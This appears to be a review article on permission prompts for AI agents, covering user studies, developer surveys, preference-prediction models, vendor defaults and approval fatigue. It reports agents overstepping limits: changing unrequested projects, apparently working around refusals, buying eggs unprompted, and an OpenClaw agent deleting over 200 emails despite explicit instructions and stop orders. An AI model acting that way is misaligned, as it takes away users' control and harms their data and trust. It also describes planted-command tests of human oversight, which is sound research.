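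Reversibility has five levels. An action may be reversible in one step, in several steps, in several steps before a deadline, in different ways at different stages, or only with outside help. Deleting an account appears at two of these levels. In one example the user can restore the account by proving ownership, and in another only customer service can restore it. The same action can therefore differ in how reversible it is, so an agent would have to know how the particular service handles deletion before it could tell the user how hard the deletion would be to undo.

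The researchers then collected examples. Fifteen people used a virtual phone to record actions that they thought users would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. A team of 16 annotators rated the impact of each action by how involved they would want to be:

- minimal, if the agent could safely act without their confirmation;
- moderate, if they had some concerns and wanted to confirm the action or see a summary first;
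- significant, if they would not let the agent do it automatically and would step in themselves.

These levels roughly correspond to "allow", "ask" and "never". The top level doesn't fully match "never", because someone who wants to delete an account personally may still be glad for the agent to find the right page.

Of the 209 recordings with complete ratings, the annotators rated 26.8% minimal, 49.3% moderate and 23.9% significant. So even among actions picked because they might make people uncomfortable, the annotators would have let about a quarter run without a prompt. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary phone use, where most actions are less consequential. In samples from the two existing collections, which consist mainly of browsing and searching, only 7.8% and 1.9% of recordings reached the moderate level.

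The first two annotators agreed on the impact level 95.0% of the time, but on reversibility only 55.5% of the time. The higher figure may overstate their agreement. If it includes the two existing collections, most of the agreement would concern obviously harmless actions, and the researchers report disputes over whether an action was moderate or significant. The low figure for reversibility is more worrying for the design of permission prompts. Trained annotators who could see the screens often disagreed about what it would take to undo an action, so an ordinary user answering a prompt may not know either. Salerno and colleagues suggest that the prompt should state whether and how the user can undo the action.

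Language models did poorly at the same task in 2024, when the best of the five tested matched the human impact rating 58% of the time. Models often overrated trivial actions, and one rated clearing an empty calculator history as significant. The models are old now, but this type of error is still relevant because an agent that treats every deletion as serious will ask for permission too often.

### What developers grant, hesitate over and refuse

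Software developers have faced real permission prompts for longer than most people. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex edit files and run commands on developers' computers, and may ask before doing so. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, 14 of whom used AI assistants daily. In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked the permission questions only of the 107 respondents who had noticed agents asking for permission or weren't sure whether they had.

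| Compared with other requests | Request or circumstance | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| | A controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| | Clearly bounded access | 81.3% |
| | A tool or vendor they trust | 57.0% |
| | Safeguards that limit risky actions | 55.1% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| | A request that doesn't match the task | 67.3% |
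| Would never grant | Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| | Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| | Root access (full administrator control of the computer) | 56.1% |
| | Deletion | 23.4% |

The 98.1% of respondents who were "more likely" to allow read-only actions may still refuse to let an agent read some files. At least 59.8% of respondents must have given both this answer and the one about sensitive data (98.1 + 61.7 − 100). For them, reading ordinary code is among the easiest things to permit, but reading a file that holds passwords is off-limits. A permission system with one setting for "read" and another for "write" would miss this distinction.

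The refusal rate for email is probably high partly because of the work these people do. A coding agent has little reason to open a developer's mail, whereas an agent asked to clear out an inbox can't start without access to it. A request from the coding agent would therefore look suspicious. The 58.9% is weak evidence about what the same people would allow an assistant that manages their email.

### One deletion and another

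The table lists deletion both as an action that makes people hesitate and as one they would never permit. If respondents could choose both answers, between 7% and 31% chose neither, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The interviews help explain why people's views on deletion differ.

The scope of a deletion is part of the explanation. One interviewee recalled an agent that was supposed to be working in a confined environment but asked to delete the C drive, the main disk on a Windows computer. Others were wary of wildcards, patterns that match many files at once. A developer who approves a wildcard deletion may not know which files it will remove, which makes the request much harder to judge than one to delete a single named temporary file.

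Users' responses to a permission request can depend on the task, even when the scope is the same. The interviewee who told the C drive story wants to know why the agent needs to delete anything, and others turn down requests that seem unrelated to what they asked for. Yan built this distinction into a questionnaire. In one item, the assistant deletes obvious junk after being asked to tidy up, and in another, it permanently deletes an old record that nobody asked it to touch.

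The damage a mistake can do depends on the environment. Many developers keep their code in Git, a system that stores earlier versions, and one interviewee relies on Git and backups to recover from errors. A deletion inside a sandbox, an isolated space that limits what the agent can reach, may destroy only copies, while the same command on a company's live system could remove customer records. Some interviewees said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and 30.8% of survey respondents agreed.

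If a developer asks an agent to remove the test files it created an hour ago, and the agent proposes to delete three named files in a sandbox, all the circumstances favour permission. If the agent instead proposes to delete everything that begins with "test" in the folder, the scope is uncertain. If the folder is also outside the sandbox and has no backup, a developer who approved the earlier request could reasonably refuse this one. Survey respondents answered questions about each circumstance separately, so the results can't show how people weigh one against another. They also can't show whether a backup would change the minds of the 23.4% who would never permit deletion. The interviewee with the C drive story would rather delete files personally even when the deletion is justified, a preference that resembles the "significant" level in the Apple classification.

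Broad permission causes a different problem, because developers no longer get to check whether an action fits the task before the agent takes it. Two interviewees described agents that did more than the task called for without breaking any technical limit. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but the agent changed other projects too. The other found that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and rewrote the README, the file that introduces a project.

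Users can also be unsure whether an agent has respected a refusal. One interviewee denied several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee felt that Codex had worked around the refusals, but could not tell whether it had instead found a legitimate alternative, as agents are designed to do.

### Shoppers and coders

Participants in Apple's sessions and the developers were both more cautious when they couldn't undo an action. Both also cared about how much the agent could reach, and both relaxed as an agent proved reliable. The Apple participants worried about payments and contact with other people, while the developers were strictest about secrets, personal data and control of the computer.

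This difference more likely comes from the different risks of booking a holiday home and editing code than from a gap between ordinary users and experts. Of the 20 people in the Apple sessions, 14 were engineers and the others were designers and product managers, and everyone had at least seen or read about such agents before. An engineer who would never give a coding agent a password might well let a shopping agent log in.

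The two studies also describe different kinds of familiarity. In the Apple sessions, people who knew a website well were willing to leave more of the task to the agent, perhaps because they could predict its steps. Developers described growing used to the prompts. This is less reassuring, because a developer who has approved 50 similar requests may have learned that the agent is reliable or may have stopped reading them.

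Developers also have more ways to control an agent than shoppers do. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect supervision, for instance by treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents interrupt or redirect agents as they work, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set constraints beforehand and 40.2% let agents run with little active monitoring. Checking at the end works better for code than for sent emails, because Git can restore the earlier version of the code.

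None of these samples represents the public. The Apple employees were speaking to coworkers about a type of product their company might build, which Cheng and colleagues acknowledge could have influenced the answers. Twelve of the 17 developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Salerno and colleagues recruited people from more employers and countries, but did so through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which may attract people with strong opinions about agents. Older adults and people with little technical experience are largely missing.

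### How carefully people say they read prompts

A participant in an Apple session encountered only a few consequential actions in 90 minutes, so wanting a prompt for each one meant very little extra effort. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the point of working faster. Another found careful reading exhausting.

In the survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 33.6% said they skim them. 31.8% said they check which file the request names, 25.2% said they focus on the command or title, and 20.6% said they approve by default. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some respondents gave more than one answer.

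In response to a separate question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. At least 22% of respondents therefore said they pay close attention but did not say they read the requests carefully. These answers could be consistent, because many respondents adjust their attention to the request: 76.6% look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected. Someone who skims a request to read a file but stops at a request to delete one could honestly give both answers. Some respondents may also be overstating how much attention they pay.

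This kind of selective attention works only if the dangerous request looks different from the routine ones. A third of respondents (33.6%) admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. Deadlines also make people less careful. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver a piece of work tested the result and shipped it without reading anything. Self-reports can't measure how often this happens, but Salerno and colleagues cite a figure from Claude Code, where users approve 93% of permission prompts.

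Approval fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what people want. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then saw the same kinds of request so often that they "stopped caring". Software that learned from those later clicks would predict that this person was happy for the agent to proceed without asking. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval alone should not count as a standing preference, because it may reflect habit or a deadline.

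## How permission choices differ between people given the same request

The developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed disagreed about deletion, but each had a different deletion in mind. Measuring how much people differ requires giving many of them the same request. Wu and colleagues did this for access to private data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, then tested whether software could predict each person's answers. If it can, an agent could ask for permission less often without applying one policy to everyone.

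### Training an assistant for the year 2049

The 203 participants were US adults from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They imagined living in 2049 and training a personal assistant, Mira, to learn which data it could share. *PrivacySim*, a separate study by Flemings and Annavaram (2026), reproduces the wording of this scenario. In one query, Mira has to pay a landlord $1,200 on Monday and label it as rent. Mira then requests the payment note, account number, account email and account password for the banking tool. The participant says yes or no to each and decides whether Mira should keep that answer permanently or ask again next time.

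People can answer in four ways. "Always share" sets the standing rule to "allow", and "never share" sets it to "never". The other two answers approve or refuse only the current request, so they amount to a standing rule of "ask".

Wu and colleagues chose eight areas of life and listed 21 tools with the data each tool needs. A language model then wrote user queries that would require those tools. Three researchers removed duplicates and grouped similar types of data, leaving 65 queries. Each participant answered permission questions about 20 of them. In five of the 20, Mira also requested data that the task didn't need, and every question included a warning that Mira or the apps might do this.

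Before seeing the scenarios, participants answered questions about how important privacy was to them and what worried them. Such questions tend to make people more cautious, and the researchers wanted participants to be as careful as they would be when training a real assistant. People aren't reminded of privacy this way in everyday use, so the overall refusal rate is probably too high for ordinary conditions. Comparisons between types of data or between people are more reliable because everyone got the same reminder.

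The scenario may also have discouraged the two "ask" answers. It told participants that with Mira they would "never have to decide each one individually", and repeatedly answering "ask me next time" gives Mira little to learn from. Even so, those two answers made up more than half of the responses about necessary data.

| Domain | Always share | Ask next time | Never share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 41.5% | 2.9% |
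| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 43.4% | 7.7% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 49.1% | 9.3% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 53.5% | 10.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 55.8% | 12.0% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 60.6% | 8.6% |
| Social | 30.4% | 61.5% | 8.1% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 60.9% | 16.9% |
| All | 33.8% | 55.5% | 10.7% |

### What changes a decision

Permission choices depended heavily on the type of data. Participants withheld a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time, although these are often essential to the task. They were far more willing to share meeting details. They were also surprisingly willing to share health data, perhaps because the tools requesting it had an obvious use for it. For the hospital-booking tool, 54.0% of answers were "always share".

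The receiving tool also seems to matter, though the kind of data shared may explain the difference better. For travel queries, 43.9% of answers about the calendar were "always share", compared with 17.8% for cloud storage, which those queries used only to fetch documents such as passport scans. The effect of the query's purpose is also hard to isolate. "Always share" was more common for the calendar in health queries (54.8%) than in work queries (43.8%), but the two sets may have needed different calendar data.

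Participants' beliefs about what the task required had a clearer effect. Earlier in the study, they had selected the data they thought Mira would need for some queries. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time if they had thought it was necessary, but only 38% of the time if they hadn't. A "yes" in this study therefore reflects both whether the person thinks the task covers the request and whether they mind sharing the data. Someone who agrees to share a workspace name may have no settled preference about it and simply assume that Mira has a reason to ask.

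Mistakes by the assistant, Mira, also made people more careful. When Mira requested unnecessary data along with the necessary data, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%, and the share who never chose "never share" fell from 32.0% to 21.2%.

Participants' stated privacy concerns predicted their choices less well than one might expect. Those who named travel as a domain where they cared most about privacy chose "always share" for 20.3% of travel data, well below the average of 36.0%. But those who named finance answered almost the same as everyone else on financial data (22.4% against 22.2%), and those who named entertainment were slightly more permissive than average in that domain. Younger participants and those who knew AI tools well were more likely to choose "always share". Men and women hardly differed, unlike in some of the payment polls.

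### Differences between people and within one person

Suppose an agent knows that one user lets it share their travel dates. That could help it predict another user's answer about travel dates, the first user's answer about bank details, or the first user's answer about a hotel address. Each prediction depends on a different kind of consistency.

Agreement between people ranges from nearly complete to an almost even split, depending on the type of data. Wu and colleagues report the standard deviation of answers for each type. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, this equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who say yes. For account credentials the figure is 0.498, close to the maximum of 0.5, so between 45% and 55% said yes. For music listening history it is 0.125, so about 98% gave the same answer. A single default would therefore suit nearly everyone for music history but only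 about half of people for credentials.

The researchers also compared pairs of participants who had answered the same requests, and 69.7% of pairs had a similarity score of at least 60%. These high scores may mainly show that most people say yes often. The score, known as Jaccard similarity, normally divides the number of items both people chose by the number that at least one chose. About four in five answers about necessary data were some form of "yes". If two people each said yes to a random 80% of requests, both would accept 64% of them and at least one would accept 96%, for a score of 67%.

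Each participant's overall willingness to share was fairly steady across domains. The percentage of requests a participant allowed in each domain had a standard deviation below 0.1 for 46.3% of participants and below 0.2 for 73.4%. Someone who allowed 90% of requests in half of the domains and 70% in the rest would have a standard deviation of 0.1. But two people who both allow 80% of travel requests and 80% of finance requests can still refuse quite different things.

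How consistently a person answered requests within a single domain depended on the domain. For entertainment and the smart home, about 85% of participants either allowed or refused every request. Around half did so for work, health and social life, and only 32% to 44% for shopping, finance and travel. Part of this gap must come from the requests themselves, because a person who agrees to three requests that almost everyone accepts looks consistent even with no particular rule in mind.

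People who seem inconsistent may also be following a rule that isn't based on domain. All ten participants whose answers varied most rated privacy as very important. In finance, they often refused to share social security numbers and bank account numbers but allowed savings goals and tax filing status. Their answers look quite consistent when grouped by how sensitive the information is.

None of these figures comes from asking the same person the same question twice. Some of the variation is probably due to indecision or carelessness, which can't be predicted.

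### Predicting the next answer

The prediction model combines what a person has decided before with what similar people decided. It works in four steps.

1. A technique called collaborative filtering, which shops also use to recommend products, looks for people whose past answers resemble the user's. It then estimates whether the user would allow a new request from how those people answered it.
2. The system discards the less reliable estimates. It keeps only those in a range where both kinds of error stayed below 5%, which covers 35.0% of requests. When the researchers kept all the estimates, accuracy fell.
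3. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the remaining estimates as written examples, such as a request for a social security number by a tax tool, marked "deny". It also receives the user's own past decisions, age range, education, gender, experience with AI and views on privacy.
4. The language model predicts "allow" or "deny" for the new request and states how confident it is.

The confidence is a score that the language model gives its own answer, not a measured probability of being right. The researchers could set a threshold and leave every request below it to the user. With no threshold, the model was right 85.1% of the time. With a threshold of 0.91, it decided only 25.9% of requests and was right on 94.4% of those, so the user would still have to answer about three in four.

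Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better on its own most confident cases, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests. On all requests, it reached 83.3%, and the language model without it reached 84.4%. Combining them therefore added little accuracy, but it helps in practice because the language model can handle types of data that nobody has yet answered questions about, which collaborative filtering can't.

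A simple baseline for judging the 85.1% is a program that allows everything. It would be right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data were "always share" and the rest were "never share". The table lists this baseline alongside the results that Wu and colleagues report for different amounts of history.

| Queries in the user's history | Accuracy | Wrongly granted, of requests the user refused | Wrongly refused, of requests the user allowed |
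|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Without any history, the model was less accurate than the program that allows everything, but safer, because it granted fewer than a third of the requests that users had refused. Adding one to four queries of history raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. Each query contains several decisions, because Mira usually requests several pieces of data at once. The first few queries mainly reduced wrongful refusals. Wrongful grants fell more slowly and were still falling at the end.

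If the model wrongly refuses access, the agent can ask the user or do without the data, but data shared by mistake can't be taken back. With a full history, users had refused about one in 14 of the requests the model granted.

Accuracy also varied widely between people. The model predicted every decision correctly for 12.7% of users, but averaged 69.7% accuracy for the fifth of users it predicted worst. One user was generally happy to share data about travel, health and the smart home, but not about social life, finance or shopping. The model predicted 49.0% of this user's decisions correctly, probably because it generalized from each group of domains to the other, expecting too little sharing in the first and too much in the second.

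The model did worst on some of the data an agent would need to book an airport ride. For payment method details, its accuracy was 59.1%, and it refused 87.5% of the requests users had allowed. These percentages may rest on very few decisions, since seven errors in eight would give exactly 87.5%. The pattern is still plausible because people disagree sharply about payment details, and similar users' answers are less useful for prediction when even those users differ.

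A more basic limitation is that the model can't predict that a user wants to be asked. The researchers trained and tested it only on "always share" and "never share", leaving out both "ask" answers, which made up more than half of the answers about necessary data. Prompting only when the model's confidence is low is a poor substitute. A user who approves every airport ride may still want to see each price first, so skipping the prompt would be wrong even if the model were very confident that the user would say yes.

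### Simulating a person from a description

An agent that could predict a person's choices from a description of that person would not need a record of past choices. Flemings and Annavaram tested whether nine language models could match the answers of 1,000 participants from five studies of privacy and AI, including 200 from the 2049 scenario. The models received information about each person's experience with AI, attitudes to privacy and, where available, demographics, but none of the person's decisions about sharing data.

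The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of answers across the five studies. On the 2049 data it matched 42.7%, whereas choosing the most common answer to each question matched 54.0%. This comparison is a little unfair to the model, because finding the most common answer requires everyone's responses, including those of the person being predicted. The 42.7% is also not comparable to the 85.1% above, because here the models had to choose among all four answers.

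Even the best single answer for each request matched only 54.0% of people's answers. Flemings and Annavaram describe the same data as highly varied, while Wu and colleagues emphasise how similar people are. These descriptions differ partly because people who agree to share something may disagree about whether the assistant should ask next time, a difference that disappears when researchers count only "yes" and "no".

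Across the five studies, models' average accuracy in predicting people's choices rose slightly, from 35.3% with no information about the person to 38.6% with their experience and attitudes. Stated attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone, which fits the weak link between concern about finance and decisions about financial data. Larger models and more reasoning made almost no difference, so newer models may not do much better with the same descriptions.

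The models did worst, at 36.5%, with people who used AI a lot and expressed little concern about privacy. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share. In the 2049 study, familiar users did share more on average, but an agent that relies on that average can still misjudge an individual. A few of a user's own decisions appear to be more useful to an agent than a profile of the user.

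### From sharing data to taking actions

Wu and colleagues limit their claims to data and note that an agent's real-world actions need separate treatment. Their results would apply to deleting a file or sending a message only if several assumptions held.

The description of a request would have to include the details people care about. For data, the model's inputs are the query, the tool and the type of data. Describing a deletion the same way, as "file tool, delete, tidy my folder", would leave out how many files are involved and whether a backup exists, both of which mattered to some of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed. Similarly, a message's wording and recipient may matter more than the fact that the agent is sending it.

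People would also have to be as consistent about actions as they are about data, and the errors would have to be tolerable. If a user would refuse 100 deletions and a model wrongly allowed 15.2% of them, the agent would carry out about 15. The agent could reduce this risk by always asking about deletions it can't reverse, but then prediction wouldn't reduce prompts for those deletions, where prompts matter most.

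*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded 20 people working with an agent on real websites. Each person did the same ten set tasks and ten of their own, for 400 sessions in all. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how often, how much and when they intervened, and whether they then let the agent continue. Some rarely intervened, some intervened often, some made brief corrections and handed back control, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. The researchers chose the number of groups, and each group averages only five people, so the exact groups matter less than the finding that people supervised the same tasks differently.

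Huq and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in, and users rated an agent with this ability 36.8% more useful. But stepping in is different from withholding permission. People intervened because the agent had clicked the wrong thing, got stuck on a menu or ignored a price limit, and only sometimes to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. Many of the tasks only involved looking things up. A model that predicts these interventions has mostly learned to predict when the agent is likely to fail.

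*Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) is the closer match. Its 15 annotators played shoppers whose profiles came from real purchase and review histories. Four or five annotators judged each of 270 cases of buying clothes or booking hotels, choosing "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". Most of the cases were favourable offers with one thing changed, such as making the sale final or removing the information about fit. This design can show what changed a decision, which the 2049 scenario mostly can't.

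Each of those changes shifted the annotators' answers considerably, even though the product and the request stayed the same. A standing rule for "buying clothes" would therefore be wrong for some purchases, whether or not it allowed automatic buying. Annotators also disagreed with one another, but each person's answers were partly predictable. Given 30 to 40 of a person's answers, a simple model predicted where that person would allow automatic buying with a median score of 0.79, where 1 is perfect, and individual scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93. The model did better than any of the 80 combinations of language model and instruction that Shimizu and colleagues tried, even when they picked the best combination for each person.

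The study is small, two of the annotators were also its authors, and nobody was spending their own money. Still, it suggests that preferences about an action can be learned from a person's own decisions, and most of its answers were "confirm first", which the data-sharing model never had to predict. However, what the model learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels, although both involve buying something. An agent that has learned how someone shops for shoes would need new evidence before booking their hotel room, and there is even less reason to think it could infer which emails it may delete from which data they share. Yan's experiment covers a wider range of 18 actions but does not try to predict individual answers.

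## What deployed agents ask about and how people answer

When someone connects a new agent to their email and types "sort out Friday's trip", the agent has no information about them yet, so it uses its vendor's default settings. Vendors' help pages list the actions that make an agent stop, and Anthropic has published data on how people respond when its coding agent asks for permission.

### What the products stop for

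OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* covers ChatGPT's rules for websites, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* covers its separate rules for connected accounts such as email. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* and Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* cover agents that work in the user's own browser. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes Claude Code's current defaults, and *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the technical detail. The table also includes the Amazon shopping feature that ConsumerAffairs describes. Vendors revise these rules often, so each row has a date.

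| Product and date | Purchases | Messages | Deletions | Account changes | Logins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT cloud browser, November 2026 | Asks | Asks if hard to reverse or binding | Asks if hard to reverse | Asks if the change creates a commitment | User signs in; the session stays open for later tasks |
| ChatGPT connected apps, September 2026 | May ask or refuse | May ask or refuse | May ask or refuse | May ask or refuse | User connects the account beforehand |
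| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Prohibited | Automated review by default on some plans | Prohibited if permanent | Creating accounts prohibited; asks before changing permissions | Asks before entering sensitive information |
| Gemini in Chrome, April 2026 | User may have to complete the payment | Asks | Asks before changing the user's data | User may have to create the account | Asks before using saved passwords |
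| Claude Code, August 2026 | Not listed | Automated review of data sent elsewhere | Automated review | Automated review of changes to access | Automated review of credential use |
| Amazon automatic purchase, 2026 | Buys at a price the customer set; 24 hours to cancel | – | – | – | – |

All three browser agents keep the user involved in a purchase. ChatGPT would ask in the chat before paying for the airport ride, and Gemini may hand over the browser so the user can pay. Claude in Chrome may not pay at all, even for a user who would let it. Amazon's customers decide earlier, by setting a price, and can still cancel, an option some UK shoppers wanted in Adyen's research.

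Some agents ask for permission before they have done anything consequential. By default, ChatGPT asks before opening a website for the first time, so comparing fares on six airline sites could take six approvals. Gemini Spark, Google's longer-running agent, asks before every task that involves web browsing. When booking a ride, for example, the user has to approve the task before knowing which ride Spark will find or what it will cost. Digital Trends reports that Spark also hands control back to the user before payments.

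OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier, now withdrawn product whose "watch mode" required users to supervise the agent on certain sites. The product's replacement can keep working after the user closes their computer, and it pauses when it needs confirmation. This suits the participants in Apple's sessions, who doubted that they would watch an agent closely in everyday use.

### Where the defaults differ from what users want

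The mismatch is clearest for sending messages. The students who tried OpenClaw and the participants in Apple's sessions both wanted to be consulted before an agent contacted someone for them. Google lists sending communications among the actions Gemini should confirm. Anthropic's list of actions that always need permission in Claude in Chrome does not include sending a message. On Max and Team plans, the default is automated review, so the agent could send the reply to the colleague without asking. Anthropic advises users to monitor the agent closely, or consider switching to manual approval, when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name.

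Reading private data gets less protection than many people asked for. One of ChatGPT's settings for connected apps lets it read data without asking but requires it to ask before making changes. With that setting, it could read the bank records in the trip example without asking. Google is more cautious and requires Gemini to get confirmation before accessing sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. The developers in Salerno and colleagues' survey similarly distinguished ordinary files from sensitive data.

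ChatGPT has four permission levels for apps, from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", but none for "never". A user who wants help with their inbox but never wants ChatGPT to delete an email can refuse each time or disconnect the account. The approval card can include a button that approves the current action and allows future low-risk ones from the same account, and OpenAI decides which later actions count as low-risk.

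### An instruction and an enforced limit

Vendors are cautious about promising that their agents will ask for permission. OpenAI writes that ChatGPT "is designed to" request confirmation, and Google writes that Gemini "aims to" do so. Google also warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission. Operator, an early OpenAI agent, became known for such a mistake. AARP recounts that it spent $31 on a dozen eggs without permission while a Washington Post columnist was testing it.

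In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety and alignment research at Meta. She had told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and do nothing until she told it to (TechBriefly, 2026). It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox before she used it on her real one. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots in which she ordered it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

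Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Her real inbox was too large for the safeguard that had worked in the trial, and the problem involved compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation to fit the amount of text a model can handle. Compaction can lose an instruction. These accounts rest largely on Yue's own posts, so the exact cause is less certain than the outcome.

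Yue had stated the limit explicitly, but only in the conversation, so it worked only as long as the model still had that text and followed it. Yan cites the case to distinguish such an instruction from a limit that the system enforces. With an enforced limit, software between the model and the mailbox blocks the deletion until the user approves it, whether or not the model still has the instruction. Yue's task only required the agent to read her email and make suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough and would have prevented the deletions.

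Weeks of successful testing did not reveal the problem because the test inbox was small. An order to stop can fail in the same way as the original instruction if the agent has to read it and comply, so a user also needs a way to shut the agent down from outside.

Help pages often don't make clear which protections are enforced and which depend on the model's behaviour. According to SecurityWeek, Chrome uses both kinds, with fixed rules and model-based checks triggering confirmations. Even an enforced prompt protects users only if they refuse the actions they should.

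### What a 93% approval rate can mean

The 93% approval rate for Claude Code that Salerno and colleagues cite comes from Anthropic. In August 2026, Anthropic put the rate at 97%. Anthropic does not explain how it calculated either percentage, so the increase may reflect a change in counting rather than in behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent asked before every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the computer) until automated review became the default. Many of the prompts were therefore probably about routine work.

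Both figures also leave out actions that no longer trigger a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. The people most annoyed by prompts therefore contribute fewer answers to the average. If users' rules mainly cover routine commands, the remaining prompts should need closer reading, so a rise to 97% is harder to explain by the requests alone.

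A high approval rate could mean that nearly all the requests were acceptable, that people had stopped reading them, or that people had doubts but approved because refusing would have slowed them down or stalled the task.

The approval rate can't settle this. Suppose users approve every request they would accept on reflection, plus a share m of those they would reject. If u is the share of all requests they would reject on reflection, the overall approval rate is 1 − u(1 − m). Each row below gives a rate of 93%.

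| Requests users would reject on reflection (u) | Share of those they approve anyway (m) |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 86% |

The top row describes perfect reviewers and the bottom row describes people who approve almost everything. Anthropic's main evidence that users are inattentive is that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual requests. People may well read plans more carefully, but rejecting a plan is also often a way to ask for a better one, and it wastes little effort because the work hasn't started. A plan also contains many choices, any of which the user might want to change.

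Other data could distinguish between the three readings. Researchers could test whether the requests were acceptable by later showing users what they had approved, along with its consequences, and asking whether they would approve it again. They could measure attention by recording how long people look at a prompt, asking them afterwards what it said, or inserting a harmless test request that any careful reader would refuse. They could test whether people approve to avoid the consequences of refusing by randomly varying what happens after a refusal, so that the agent offers some users an alternative and simply stops for others. If approvals fell when an alternative was available, some users must have been approving requests because refusing would stop the agent.

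### What phone permissions showed earlier

Some of this evidence comes from earlier research on phones. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. In both studies, 17% of participants paid attention to the list, and 3% of the online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Most people who installed an app had therefore agreed to permissions they had not read or did not understand.

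Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, compared those blanket approvals with what people wanted in particular situations. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded when apps used protected data or functions. Participants then looked at screenshots from some of those moments and said whether they would have wanted to block the request. At least 80% would have blocked at least one, and together they would have blocked more than a third of the requests.

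Participants objected most often when a request seemed unrelated to the app's purpose or when the data was private. An agent that reads bank records to plan a trip could raise both objections. The sample was small, and blocking a request in an interview doesn't break an app the person is trying to use. In practice, people could therefore block fewer than a third of requests.

Research on browser warnings suggests that people don't ignore them all. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past about a third of Firefox's warnings about a website's security certificate, but 70.2% of Chrome's. Such a wide gap for the same problem suggests that a warning's design and frequency affect how people respond, though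 the two browsers also have different users.

Approval fatigue is a form of habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) measured habituation in a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings when they installed apps on their phones. Participants heeded the warnings less and less over time, but the decline was smaller when the warnings kept changing in appearance. A coding agent can show more prompts in an afternoon than a phone user sees in weeks, so approval fatigue could set in much faster.

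### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic has run a planted-request test, which can measure attention to permission prompts. A research firm paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

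Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Automated review blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomised when the commands appeared, and testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Fatigue within the session can't explain why testers approved about 83% of these commands early on. They may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in other work, failed to recognise the danger, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage.

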